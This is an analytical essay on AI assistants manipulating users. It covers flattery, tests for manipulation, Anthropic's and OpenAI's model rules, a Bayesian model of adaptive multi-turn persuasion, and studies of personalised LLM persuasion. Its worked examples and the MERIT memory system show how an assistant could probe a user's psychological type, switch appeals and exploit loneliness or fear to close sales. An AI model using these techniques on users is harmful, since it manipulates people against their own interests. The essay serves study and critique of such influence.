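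Users sometimes ask for flattery. Suppose a user has told the assistant that criticism makes them stop writing poems, and now asks it to say that their latest one is good. If the poem is weak and the user believes the praise, this is manipulation on Noggle's account, because the assistant has tried to create a false belief. Cohen also thinks that a lot of everyday reassurance is manipulation, but denies that manipulation is typically bad. Cohen's view seems about right for a poem the user will keep private. It would be different if the user were about to pay a publisher £3,000, because a request for encouragement isn't consent to be misled about a decision that depends on the poem's quality. The assistant can usually avoid the problem by praising what is good in the poem.

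Influence that nobody intended is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a company lets software test thousands of variations in its assistant's wording and keep those that increase renewals. The software ends up with a version that mentions a user's loneliness shortly before the subscription runs out. No employee chose this or knows about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia, discussing a similar algorithm, sets out several possible responses. One could hold that manipulation never requires intent, or that the software manipulates only in a loose sense. Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as influencing someone without regard to whether the method shows them reasons, which fits the software well. A similar option is to blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent such influence.

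An engineer could check for intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense. If the system would stop mentioning loneliness once doing so no longer raised renewals, it is behaving as though it mentions loneliness to raise them. Whether a person planned this matters a great deal for blame and punishment but much less for protecting users, because someone who renews out of loneliness loses the same money either way.

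### Tests an assistant could apply

A designer could ask whether a message would still influence the user if the assistant truthfully explained how it works and why it is sending it now. Adding "I'm mentioning the screening test because of what you told me about your father" would not weaken the advice, but adding "I'm offering you the upgrade now because you make poor decisions after a night shift" would undermine the offer. This disclosure test is easy to apply because it needs no theory of what is good for the user, but the free bet passes it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation and warns that relying on it can backfire.

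The free bet fails a different test, which is whether the influence serves what the user would want after thinking it over with the relevant facts. The health plan, the night-time upgrade and the message about shame also fail this test, on any likely guess about what these users want. But somebody has to make that guess, and an assistant that is confident about what a person "really" wants may override what they ask for. The hidden nudge towards an operation would also pass this test. It makes sense to use the two tests together, so that the assistant explains what it is doing and the user decides whether it serves their aims.

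One can also ask whether a message gives reasons. "Do you really want to leave this to chance?" offers no facts that bear on the decision, unlike "This test looks for the same kind of cancer, and it's free." Emotional messages can give reasons too, since fear of a real danger is a reason to act, and graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative to most people. A remembered detail should also support the choice it is used to promote. The airline customer's shortage of money, for instance, was a reason to take the refund, not the voucher. But a message can contain only good reasons and still mislead by omission, as the coaching offer does by leaving out the union.

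The last test comes from privacy theory and concerns the information itself. Nissenbaum, who co-wrote *Online Manipulation*, developed the theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *Contextual integrity* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis, which is normal to share with a doctor but a violation to pass on to an advertising network. Whether a flow follows the norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared.

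Assistants are an odd case for this theory because the same assistant may hear about an illness in the morning, help with a tax return at noon and recommend products in the evening. When it uses the fear of cancer to sell the health plan, no new recipient learns anything. The only change is that the assistant uses information the user gave to get help with a medical worry to make a sale. Under contextual integrity, we can condemn the sale without showing that the user's judgement suffered. For the same reason, the theory is a poor definition of manipulation. An assistant that mentioned the user's cancer worries in an email to their employer would violate the norms of the medical conversation without trying to influence the user. And if a gambler confided in the betting company's own assistant, the company could argue that offering a free bet stays within the norms of that setting.

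### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies have written versions of these tests into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for the model. The constitution forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, a condition close to Noggle's. The constitution also includes a form of the disclosure test, under which Claude should suspect that something has gone wrong if it would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not have it manipulate users against those users' interests,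 for example through false urgency.

Under those rules, Claude should refuse to send the message about shame, whatever the business's instructions. It should also refuse to offer the free bet, because the ban on exploiting weaknesses applies even when nothing is hidden. The constitution is more general about personal information. It lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh and prohibits Claude from helping businesses collect users' data illegally.

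OpenAI has more detailed rules about memory. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to safeguarding users' privacy and to not allowing its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these principles are unchanged. The new version has a section on context, which covers memories and earlier conversations. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated or misread information. It should distinguish what users have told it from what it has inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If the matter is sensitive or unclear, it should state its assumption or ask.

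The new section also adopts contextual integrity by name. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. That is an easy case, since hardly anyone would defend the disclosure. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A harder example would involve an assistant using the pregnancy to influence the user herself, perhaps by recommending a product she may not need.

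According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI wants the model to work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally where it can. This could make influence harder to notice. The main protection is a rule that the model must fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context, so that users never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, influence that a user can uncover with one question is arguably not hidden. But this protection depends on the user suspecting something and asking, and on the model knowing why it wrote what it did.

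OpenAI also uses the considered-aims test, but limits it. It asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to reflect, for instance before sending an angry email. The model may raise these points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This rules out many hidden nudges, even kind ones. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises not to use system prompts to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That promise covers ChatGPT, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested hidden sales instructions from a business using someone else's model.

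Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents require.

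## How does adapting over many turns differ from tailoring one message?

The disclosure test and the considered-aims test judge one message at a time. An assistant that talks to the same person for months can learn from their replies. If a warning about redundancy doesn't sell the coaching plan on Monday, the assistant can mention on Thursday that most people in the user's department have signed up, and record which message worked.

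Single-message tailoring fits one message to a fixed profile, without learning from the reply, whereas adapting over many turns means choosing each message based on how the person answered the last one. Tutors and doctors adapt this way all the time. It becomes adaptive multi-turn exploitation when an assistant repeatedly tries to influence a person, observes the response and adjusts its approach, either against that person's interests or without regard to them.

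### The formal difference

Let $\theta$ stand for the kind of person the user is, for example someone who responds to fear of loss. A tailoring system has a profile $x$, which gives each kind of person a probability $p(\theta \mid x)$. It picks the message $m$ with the best chance of success:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x)\, P(\text{success} \mid m, \theta)$$

An adaptive system can start from the same profile, which supplies its first belief, $b_1(\theta)$. After it sends message $m_t$ and receives reply $r_t$, it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

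$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\, P(r_t \mid m_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t(\theta')\, P(r_t \mid m_t, \theta')}$$

It then chooses messages with the remaining turns in mind:

$$V_t(b_t) = \max_m \mathbb{E}\left[\text{payoff}_t + V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $V_t$ is the most the system can expect to gain from turn $t$ onwards. Tailoring a single message has no counterpart to the term $V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})$, the value of everything that happens later. Because of that term, a message that produces no sale can still be the best one to send, if the reply will make later messages more effective. A language model can roughly approximate this without solving the equations, by reading a list of what worked before and writing accordingly.

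Tailoring and adapting can also draw on different evidence. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes between persuasion profiles based on questionnaires and those based on a person's behaviour. A questionnaire is enough for tailoring, but an adaptive system needs data on what people do.

### A worked example

Suppose the user in the coaching example is equally likely to be one of two types. A fear type responds to warnings about what they might lose, and a social type responds to social proof, or evidence of what other people do. An appeal that matches the user's type succeeds 30% of the time, and a mismatched one 10%.

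If the assistant knows nothing about the user and sends one message, its chance of success is

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.20.$$

A profile that identifies the right type 70% of the time raises this to

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.24.$$

Now give the assistant two tries and no profile. If it makes the fear appeal twice, both attempts fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ for a fear type and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for a social type. The chance that at least one succeeds is

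$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.49) + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.35.$$

If it switches to social proof after the fear appeal fails, exactly one of its two appeals matches, whichever type the user is:

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37.$$

Trying again therefore adds 15 percentage points even if the assistant learns nothing, and switching adds only two more because one failure is weak evidence. It lowers the probability that the user is a fear type from 50% to $0.35 / 0.80$, or about 44%.

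A longer record is much more informative. Say the assistant has backed ten earlier suggestions with a fear appeal, and the user followed four of them. The probability of any particular sequence with four successes and six failures is

$$0.3^4 \times 0.7^6 \approx 0.000953 \quad \text{for a fear type,}$$

$$0.1^4 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.000053 \quad \text{for a social type.}$$

Since both types were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

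$$P(\text{fear type} \mid 4 \text{ of } 10) = \frac{0.000953}{0.000953 + 0.000053} \approx 0.95.$$

The next fear appeal then succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.29$.

That is nine points better than a blind message and five better than the 70% profile, and the advantage applies to every later suggestion. But learning can't raise the chance of success on a single attempt above 30%. The record in this example is also luckier than average. A fear type would follow three suggestions out of ten on average, which would put the probability that the person is a fear type at 82%, and a record of two out of ten would leave it at 55%. An assistant needs many attempts to learn much about one person, and it needs to remember how they turned out. A single conversation rarely provides enough attempts, but months of conversation might.

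Instead of guessing, the assistant could also ask a question that doesn't promote anything, such as "When you made your last big decision, did you think more about the risks or about what other people had done?" If an honest answer revealed the user's type, every later appeal would match it. The table compares this approach with alternating the two appeals, which is the best the assistant can do without asking.

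| Turns available | Chance of at least one success, alternating appeals | Chance if the first turn is a question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |

If an assistant has only two turns to influence a user, asking a question to learn about them wastes an attempt. With three or more turns, what it learns makes up for the lost attempt, so an assistant that expects a long relationship has more reason to spend time finding out about someone. The user might see such a question as friendly interest.

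### What changes if the user grows suspicious?

The example assumes that people respond to the fifth attempt just as they did to the first. If a failed appeal instead makes the user suspicious and halves the chance that the next one works, the chance of success over two tries is 27.5% when the fear appeal is repeated and 28.5% when the second try uses a different appeal. The second attempt then adds about half as much as before.

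Adapting can backfire if the change of approach reveals what the assistant is doing. A user who hears about redundancy on Monday and about enthusiastic colleagues on Thursday may realise that the assistant is trying out sales pitches. If that halves the second appeal's chance of success, while repeating the same appeal arouses no suspicion, switching gives 28.5% and repeating gives the original 35%. Switching stops being worthwhile once suspicion reduces the second appeal's chance of success by more than about 12%.

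A user's suspicion can also cancel the advantage of what the assistant has already learned. After the record of four successes in ten, a suspicious user would accept the next fear appeal about 14% of the time, less often than an unsuspecting stranger would accept one made without any knowledge of them. The assistant would also learn less from further refusals, because it couldn't tell whether a bad choice of appeal or general distrust had caused them.

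It is unclear how well suspicion protects real people. In the headset experiment by Wei and colleagues, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness fell by an estimated 1.57 points out of 7 around the time of the announcement, but participants' opinions moved towards its side about as much afterwards as before. Whatever caused the fall, people may feel less persuaded without being influenced less.

### What happened when systems adapted to real people?

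Software that learns which appeals work on whom is older than today's assistants. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) reports that an online shop earned more with such a system than with a version that didn't adapt. In a larger and more informative trial, Kaptein and van Halteren emailed 1,129 users of a commercial activity monitor reminders to upload their data. One group always got a plain reminder. A second got a reminder with an appeal to authority, which had scored best in a pretest. A third got a random rotation of the plain reminder and appeals to authority, scarcity and what other users did. For the fourth, the system learned from each person's responses.

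The system estimated how likely each kind of reminder was to work on each user as

$$\frac{k + M\mu}{n + M},$$

where $k$ is the number of successes in $n$ attempts, $\mu$ is the success rate expected in advance, and $M$ sets how many observations that expectation is worth. For authority, $\mu$ was 0.52 and $M$ works out at about 1.5, so one success in five attempts would lower the estimate to 27%. To choose a reminder, the system drew a random number from the probability distribution for each kind and sent the one with the highest draw. Kinds it had rarely tried had wide distributions and sometimes won the draw, so it went on testing them.

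The benefit was small. Adaptive reminders led to an upload within a day 26.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for the random rotation, 24.2% for authority alone and 28.5% for the plain reminder. All the reminders became less effective as users received more of them. In the researchers' statistical model, this decline was slowest with the adaptive system, significantly slower than with the plain reminder or authority alone, but not clearly slower than with the random rotation. The random rotation is the most important comparison because it also varied the messages but did not learn. The trial therefore gives little evidence that learning about individuals helped. The system also had little data to learn from, since each person received about nine reminders, divided among four kinds.

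A medical trial had far more data on each person. In Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, 29 patients with diabetes received daily text messages for six months. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether they took their medicine, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, used these records to choose the content of the messages. After adjustment for differences between the groups, their adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1) than that of 31 patients who got no messages. The trial did not compare the personalized messages with ordinary reminders, which might have worked just as well.

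An exploratory analysis found that 16 of the 29 patients responded about equally to every kind of message. An adaptive system has no preference to learn in people like that. An earlier computer simulation, *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* (2014), predicted that learning would improve adherence by 5 to 14 points over existing methods. It assumed that a message helps only if it matches the patient's particular problem, such as forgetfulness or worry about side effects. My coaching example makes a milder version of this assumption, so it exaggerates what an assistant can gain by learning if many people respond like those 16 patients.

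### Do language models try to find out what will work?

A language model could in principle plan its questions as the table suggests. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested this with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Revealing the right two facts would persuade the target, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal. The target was a simple program that strictly followed its assigned preferences, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing.

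When o3 could see what the target knew and valued, it succeeded in 65% of games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. When it had to learn this by asking, it succeeded in 6%, compared with 29% for people. o3's 6% was no better than the result of revealing facts at random. In those games, o3 asked fewer questions than people (4.7 against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

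This weakness mattered much less with real people who held their own opinions. When o3 couldn't see their views, it asked an average of 0.6 questions per game and still succeeded in 43% of games, about as often as human persuaders. When it could see their answers to a short survey, it succeeded in 94% of games. That figure comes from only 18 games, and the size of the improvement depends on which games the researchers exclude. Still, the results suggest that stored memory could matter more to a model like o3 than the opportunity to ask questions, because o3 was poor at finding things out but good at using what was already in its prompt, though newer models may be better at asking.

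### MERIT and its simulated customers

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts this kind of knowledge into the prompt. The system plays an agent who sells car insurance to the same customers year after year, and it keeps four kinds of memory about each of them.

| Memory | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Session | A summary of the conversation, the customer's income bracket and personality type, and whether the agent persuaded them |
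| Persuasion state | Running estimates of trust, price sensitivity, readiness to decide and response to different appeals |
| Strategy and outcome | A weight for each kind of appeal, which rises if the customer is moving towards a decision when the agent uses it |
| Concession | The opening price, the discounts requested, the agent's offers and how the bargaining ended |

MERIT updates its estimate of trust with a moving average, $x_t = \gamma x_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, x_t^{\text{sig}}$, where $x_t^{\text{sig}}$ is the signal from the latest turn and $\gamma$ is the weight on the previous estimate. One irritable reply therefore lowers the estimate only a little.

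The system also has a library of explanations for why particular replies should work on each customer. To build it, the model wrote three possible replies at each turn of the customer's earlier conversations. GPT-5 scored them and explained why the best one was persuasive. In a new conversation, MERIT retrieves the eight most relevant explanations and adds them to the prompt along with the memories. The model's weights never change, so a company could build something similar around a model it doesn't own. The customer never saw the three replies, so the library records GPT-5's opinion of what would work, whereas the strategy memory at least follows how the customer responded.

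The customers come from PERSIST, a dataset the same researchers made. It contains 643 dialogues with 60 invented customers, covering insurance renewals from 2015 to 2025. Between renewals, customers may have accidents, lose their jobs or have a claim go badly, which changes how they bargain and how much they trust the agent. People wrote some of the customers' lines and checked the dialogues, but language models wrote most of the text.

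Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how persuasive MERIT's replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. With a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, MERIT scored 4.10 and the best of eleven alternative methods scored 3.79. With a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, MERIT scored 4.74. Despite its more elaborate memory, it was barely ahead of the best alternative, which keeps a running summary of past conversations and scored 4.68. Human annotators who compared replies from the small model judged that MERIT did more to advance the sale than the running summary in 51 of 75 cases, and less in 15.

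Another result makes the scores harder to interpret. When the researchers removed any one of the four memories, or the library, the small model's score fell to between 2.24 and 2.57, below the 3.25 it scored with no memory. Kirti and colleagues conclude that the parts depend on one another, but it is hard to see why an agent that has lost only its bargaining records should do worse than one that remembers nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the conversations, also wrote customers' replies for the dataset and helped to choose the agent's appeals, so it was partly judging its own work. The scores also measure only how persuasive a reply looked, since the study did not test whether anyone bought insurance.

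### More turns or better knowledge?

In the coaching example, most of the benefit of a second attempt came from trying again rather than from learning about the person. Studies that compare short and long conversations need to separate these two effects, and most don't.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) starts from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can sway a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose 30% of users would benefit from the coaching plan, and users buy only if they think they have at least a 50% chance of benefiting. An assistant that recommends the plan only to those who would benefit sells it to 30% of users. If it also recommends the plan to three in seven of the others, 60% of users receive a recommendation, and exactly half of those would benefit. A rational user who knows this policy still follows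 the advice, so sales double. The theory's main constraint is that the listener's possible beliefs after the message must average to the belief they started with, $\mathbb{E}[\mu] = \mu_0$. Here, 60% of users end up believing they have a 50% chance of benefiting and the rest believe they have none, which averages to 30%.

In Cheng and You's experiments, seven language models argued for 475 claims, and a simulated user, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, rated its agreement on a seven-point scale. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, shifted agreement by an average of 0.23 points after one round of argument (the static setting) and 1.27 points after three rounds (the dynamic setting). Cheng and You attribute the difference to adaptive strategies. But no group received three rounds of arguments written in advance, so the difference could come from hearing more arguments.

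The effect of extra rounds also depends heavily on which model simulates the user. With Mistral-7B as the simulated user, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points in one round and 1.81 in three. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 0.71 and 1.06. Two more rounds added only about a third of a point with each of these models, compared with a full point with Llama.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of multiple turns from the effect of knowledge about the user. Each simulated user has a hidden profile that includes occupation, personality and speaking style. Models try to change the user's opinion in a debate, improve their outlook in a counselling session or get them to agree to an everyday request. DeepSeek-v3.2 plays the user and also scores the result out of 9. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive of the ten models tested, with an average score of 5.79.

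In a separate test, five models debated for six turns. The stronger models became more persuasive throughout, while the weaker ones levelled off. Scores for how well the arguments fitted the user stopped rising before scores for persuasion did, so the later gains probably came more from additional arguments than from a better understanding of the user.

Models scored 18.24% higher for persuasion on average when Han and colleagues gave them the user's full profile and instructions to plan with it. To check that the profile's content mattered, they also gave two models a profile as unlike the user's as possible. DeepSeek-v3.2 averaged 4.47 with no profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one. In debates, though, even the wrong profile raised its score from 4.81 to 5.17, about a third of the improvement from the right one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from planning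 around a listener, even when the profile is wrong.

The researchers also trained a small model to predict the profile from the conversation so far, which is adaptation in the formal sense. With these predictions, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 5.05, gaining about 70% of the improvement that the full profile provided. The weaker Qwen3-8B gained only 28%.

### What simulated users cannot show

In the full-profile test, the model sees the same profile that the simulated user is instructed to follow, which gives it an unrealistic advantage. No set of notes determines what a real person will do, and the notes that memory systems keep are often wrong. Han and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate, but only five people took part, in 50 conversations. The correlation between the persuasion scores was 0.45, which is moderate at best.

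Over many turns, people's beliefs can also shift and then partly shift back. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue against people's opinions and asked them after each of its messages how far they agreed with the claim under discussion. In the 84 conversations the researchers sorted by pattern, 44 people barely changed their views, while the other 40 shifted substantially early on and then drifted partly back. Comparing only opinions before and after the conversation would not show that partial reversal. The conversations were short, usually with four messages from GPT-5, and being asked repeatedly may have changed some answers. Even so, the results don't support the idea that each extra turn makes a person easier to persuade.

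In the same belief-tracing study, the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a program that only repeated one sentence declaring the claim true or false. Ordinary simulated users, which were language models prompted to play a person, moved an average of 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale than when GPT-5 gave them arguments. In one case, repetition moved the simulated user by 89 points, while GPT-5 moved it by less than one. Among six persuaders, the program ranked first with one kind of prompted user and second with another, ahead of several leading models.

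Moore and colleagues built a more realistic simulated user that keeps an explicit set of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims, treats each as evidence for or against those beliefs, and updates their probabilities before writing a reply. Against this user, the repeating program came last. A language model rated this user's transcripts about as humanlike as real ones (81 out of 100 against 80), while ordinary simulated users scored about 64. But when the researchers used it to predict particular people's beliefs, its average error was 0.143, barely better than the 0.145 of the ordinary simulated users.

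A system that learns persuasion from simulated users may learn what works on language models rather than on people, which is a serious problem for adaptive persuasion research. Simulated users can show that a design like MERIT runs and make it easier to compare versions, but they can't show whether a person would pay £40 a month, ask their sister first, or feel differently a week later. They also can't show whether months of attempts would wear a person down or make them more wary, since a decade of insurance renewals in PERSIST is only generated text.

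A trial with people could measure the effect of learning directly. Two groups would hear the same appeals equally often over several months. Each person's own replies would determine the order of the appeals in one group, and somebody else's replies would determine it in the other. Among these studies, the closest comparison is the random rotation in Kaptein and van Halteren's trial, where the adaptive system had no clear advantage.

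## Does personal information make a single AI conversation more persuasive?

An assistant that knows a user is afraid of losing their job might be better at selling them coaching in a single conversation, even before it has learned anything from their replies. Researchers have tested for this advantage in tens of thousands of people, though mostly with political opinions rather than sales. The best-known results seem to conflict. Researchers often cite one experiment as showing that personal information raises the odds of persuasion by about 80%, but in a much larger one, the benefit was less than half a percentage point.

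### What the 81.7% figure compares

The higher figure comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which people in the United States debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Some opponents of each kind received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes. Those who faced GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's side than those who faced a person who had not received them.

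That was a working paper with 820 participants. After the remaining debates, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported an 81.2% increase in the odds for 900 participants (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). An increase of that size would raise an even chance to about 64%.

Both figures compare an informed GPT-4 with an uninformed human, so they combine the effect of the information with the effect of debating GPT-4. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The published article originally reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) puts the increase in the odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. With only 150 debates in each condition,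 the experiment is too small to tell whether the information had no benefit or more than doubled the odds.

The six facts did not clearly help human debaters either. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the facts, so any benefit probably came from its choice of arguments.

### Better than what?

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,788 people in total, that mostly used personality instead of demographics. ChatGPT wrote adverts and political appeals to suit particular traits or moral values. In one experiment, participants compared an iPhone advert written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and the more extraverted they were, the more they tended to prefer the extravert version. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically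 significant.

Most of these experiments compared a message that suited the person with one written for somebody else, so they can't show whether a good match makes a message more persuasive or a bad match makes it less so. Only the final experiment compared personalised adverts with generic ones. Its 297 participants had taken a personality test months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advert based on their most pronounced trait. For a weekend in Rome, participants whose first advert was personalised rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and they were willing to spend $117 more. For Nike trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and both could be due to chance.

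In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested short political messages that GPT-4 wrote using correct facts about the reader, incorrect ones or none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

| Issue | Incorrect facts | Correct facts | Generic message |
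|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 |

On NATO, the personalised message was nearly five points more persuasive than the mismatched one, but almost three points less persuasive than the generic one. Without the generic message for comparison, personalisation would have appeared to help. Across the issues, on average, the personalised messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from either of the others. Teeny and Matz warned against treating this as proof that personalisation doesn't work, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that other methods or better models might produce a benefit.

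### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives by far the most precise estimate for conversations. It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. The first added the participant's initial opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the prompt. The second trained models on conversations that included this information. The third trained a second model to use the information to pick the most persuasive of several replies. The last two methods also used nine demographic and political facts about the participant. On average, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64),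 and none of the methods added more than one point.

Other changes had larger effects than personalisation. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Training a second model to pick persuasive replies added 2.32 points for open models, but much less for the leading commercial ones. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the effect of personalisation was roughly equal to that of one or two extra claims.

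This result is compatible with the corrected comparison from the debates, which was too imprecise to rule out such a small benefit. Participants could explain their views during the conversation, so even a model without a profile could respond to them. The experiment measured only what the profile added to that, and some of the profile may have duplicated what people would have told the model anyway. The small benefit therefore doesn't show that models gain almost nothing from knowing about the person they are talking to.

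### Have later experiments settled it?

Experiments from 2026 also produced mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short charity appeals and let them donate part of a ten-cent bonus. A model and human writers tailored some appeals to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals written for the wrong kind of reader did worse, while in the second, with 642, appeals written for the right kind did better. Both experiments used single posts, so they don't replicate the debates.

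In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 people texts to read on ten topics where opinions had shifted most in the GPT-4 debates. GPT-4's personalised texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. The study had no unpersonalised GPT-4 texts, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation, but it shows that adding a profile doesn't guarantee persuasion.

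*Tailored Truths* (2025), an earlier debate experiment, found that a debater using personalisation alone shifted opinions by 0.48 points, compared with 0.78 for a simple debater, though the estimates were imprecise. A system that combined personalisation with statistics did better than either.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave models very different kinds of information. Someone's age and education reveal little about which argument will persuade them to keep the penny in circulation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the view that personalisation needs richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values. But adding more facts doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages based on nine attributes were no more persuasive than messages based on one. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it tended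 to write one sentence for each trait instead of a coherent advert.

The information's relevance to the decision probably matters more. In the policy game described in the previous section, o3 persuaded real people far more often when it could see their survey answers. Similarly, a fear of losing one's job is relevant to buying career coaching, but not to views on sanctions against China.

None of these experiments gave a model months of a person's private conversations. The closest substitutes were a few survey answers, a written explanation of one political opinion and a personality test. The models were also unfamiliar to the participants, whereas someone may have trusted their own assistant for a year. The small average effect in the largest study is therefore good evidence about the effect of adding a profile to a political conversation, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using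 intimate disclosures.

A model may also fail to use personal information unless instructed to. Before their headset experiment, Wei and colleagues had judges look for signs that a chatbot had adapted its replies to a person's emotions. Such signs were found in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had the person's bodily signals and an instruction to use them, but in 2.8% when it had the signals alone.

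Agreeing with the user may be a simpler way for an assistant to use what it knows about them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic with GPT-5 for a few minutes. Participants found the assistant more trustworthy and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect, except that introverts trusted an introverted assistant less. The trust an assistant gains by agreeing with someone on one subject could make them more receptive to its advice on another, even though the agreement itself doesn't change their mind.

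How much personal information helps also depends on the subject. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip to Rome offers more to personalise than a pair of trainers, because an advert can emphasise museums for one person and nightlife for another. Career coaching is probably more like the trip, since the assistant can relate its advice to a particular manager or a rumoured reorganisation.

Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems, and others measure whether it changes an opinion or a choice. In a preregistered experiment by Matz and colleagues, people rated messages matched to them as more effective but were not clearly willing to pay more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also used ratings of persuasiveness, and found consistent but small benefits from matching political adverts to personality. Such ratings can show that a message appeals to someone, but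 not that it would lead them to spend £40 a month.

### How long does the effect last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On UK policy questions, AI moved opinions about 14 points further than a neutral conversation did, while elite debaters moved them 8.3 points.

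This advantage came mainly from the amount of information in the AI's messages. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI normally made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under these limits. The models were highly persuasive even though they had no long history with the people they were talking to.

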